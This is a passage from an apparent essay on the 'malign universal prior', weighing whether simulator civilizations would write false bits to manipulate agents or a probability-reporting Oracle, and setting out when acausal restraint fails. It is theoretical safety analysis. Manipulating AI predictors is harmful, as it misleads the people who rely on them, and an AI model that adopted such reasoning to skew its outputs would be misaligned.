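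If Kosoy is right, changing the target's decision theory leaves the underlying problem in place. A UDT target with cartesian beliefs can turn down threats, but it will still evacuate the valley.

### When manipulators are also possible victims

Nostalgebraist gives another reason to expect that the simulators won't try to manipulate anyone. If everyone lives in some computable universe and uses the universal prior to work out which one, the would-be manipulators rely on the same prior as their victims. By writing false bits into their output channels, they spend resources helping to make such reasoning go wrong. Nostalgebraist also asks who would be left to deceive if they had all "read Paul's post".

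Agents who choose a policy using FDT or UDT can see that if they choose to manipulate the prior, others like them will too. They would all be better off if nobody did, so none of them does. Their restraint makes it safe for them to keep using the prior naively. They could reach this understanding without simulating one another, through the kind of mutual argument Critch describes in *acausal normalcy*.

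Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a civilization gains 2 by manipulating and loses 5 when someone manipulates it. If each civilization is both a manipulator and a target, and they all decide alike, manipulation is worth 2 − 5 = −3 and restraint is worth 0. The argument works well for civilizations like these, but it depends on three assumptions about who the targets are.

First, the manipulators have to be vulnerable themselves. Civilizations in very simple universes have a lot of influence over the prior and may be at little risk themselves. If such a civilization has only a 1% chance of becoming a victim, manipulation is worth 2 − 0.05 = 1.95 to it. A UDT agent might still refrain, because it chooses its policy without assuming that it lives in a simple universe. But if it weights universes by the universal prior, the simple ones get most of the weight. If the manipulators' universes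 get 1000 times as much weight as the victims', the gain of 2 counts as 2000 against the victims' loss of 5.

Second, the targets have to make decisions the same way the simulators do. The commenter who debated this with nostalgebraist pictures the typical victim as an agent that follows causal decision theory and never checks whether the universes it considers contain manipulators. There may be whole worlds of such agents, perhaps because the process that produced them didn't train them to do otherwise. The simulators' restraint doesn't change how these agents behave, and the simulators will never be in their position, so manipulation is simply worth 2 to the simulators and −5 to the victims. The commenter thinks the simulators would bother only with victims who can affect something important, are clever enough to consider that they might be in a simulation, and aren't clever enough to ignore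 blackmail.

A target that is only a tool breaks the symmetry in the same way. An Oracle that reports probabilities has no policy about manipulating anyone, and its users may never have thought about simulators.

Third, nearly all the simulators have to take part, because even a small share of them can shift the prediction. If their full advantage over the camera program is 1000 to 1, the holdouts' share would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for the target to be 99% confident of the true bit. An agreement among civilizations that reason alike can't guarantee this, because it doesn't affect those that reason differently.

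Nostalgebraist and the commenter end up mostly agreeing, but they describe different ways for manipulation to disappear. In nostalgebraist's version, everyone trusts the prior and nobody abuses it. In the commenter's, nobody abuses it because the agents worth manipulating have learned not to use it unfiltered. The second is much more stable because a lone manipulator would find nobody who acted on what he wrote, whereas in the first he would find many trusting and valuable targets.
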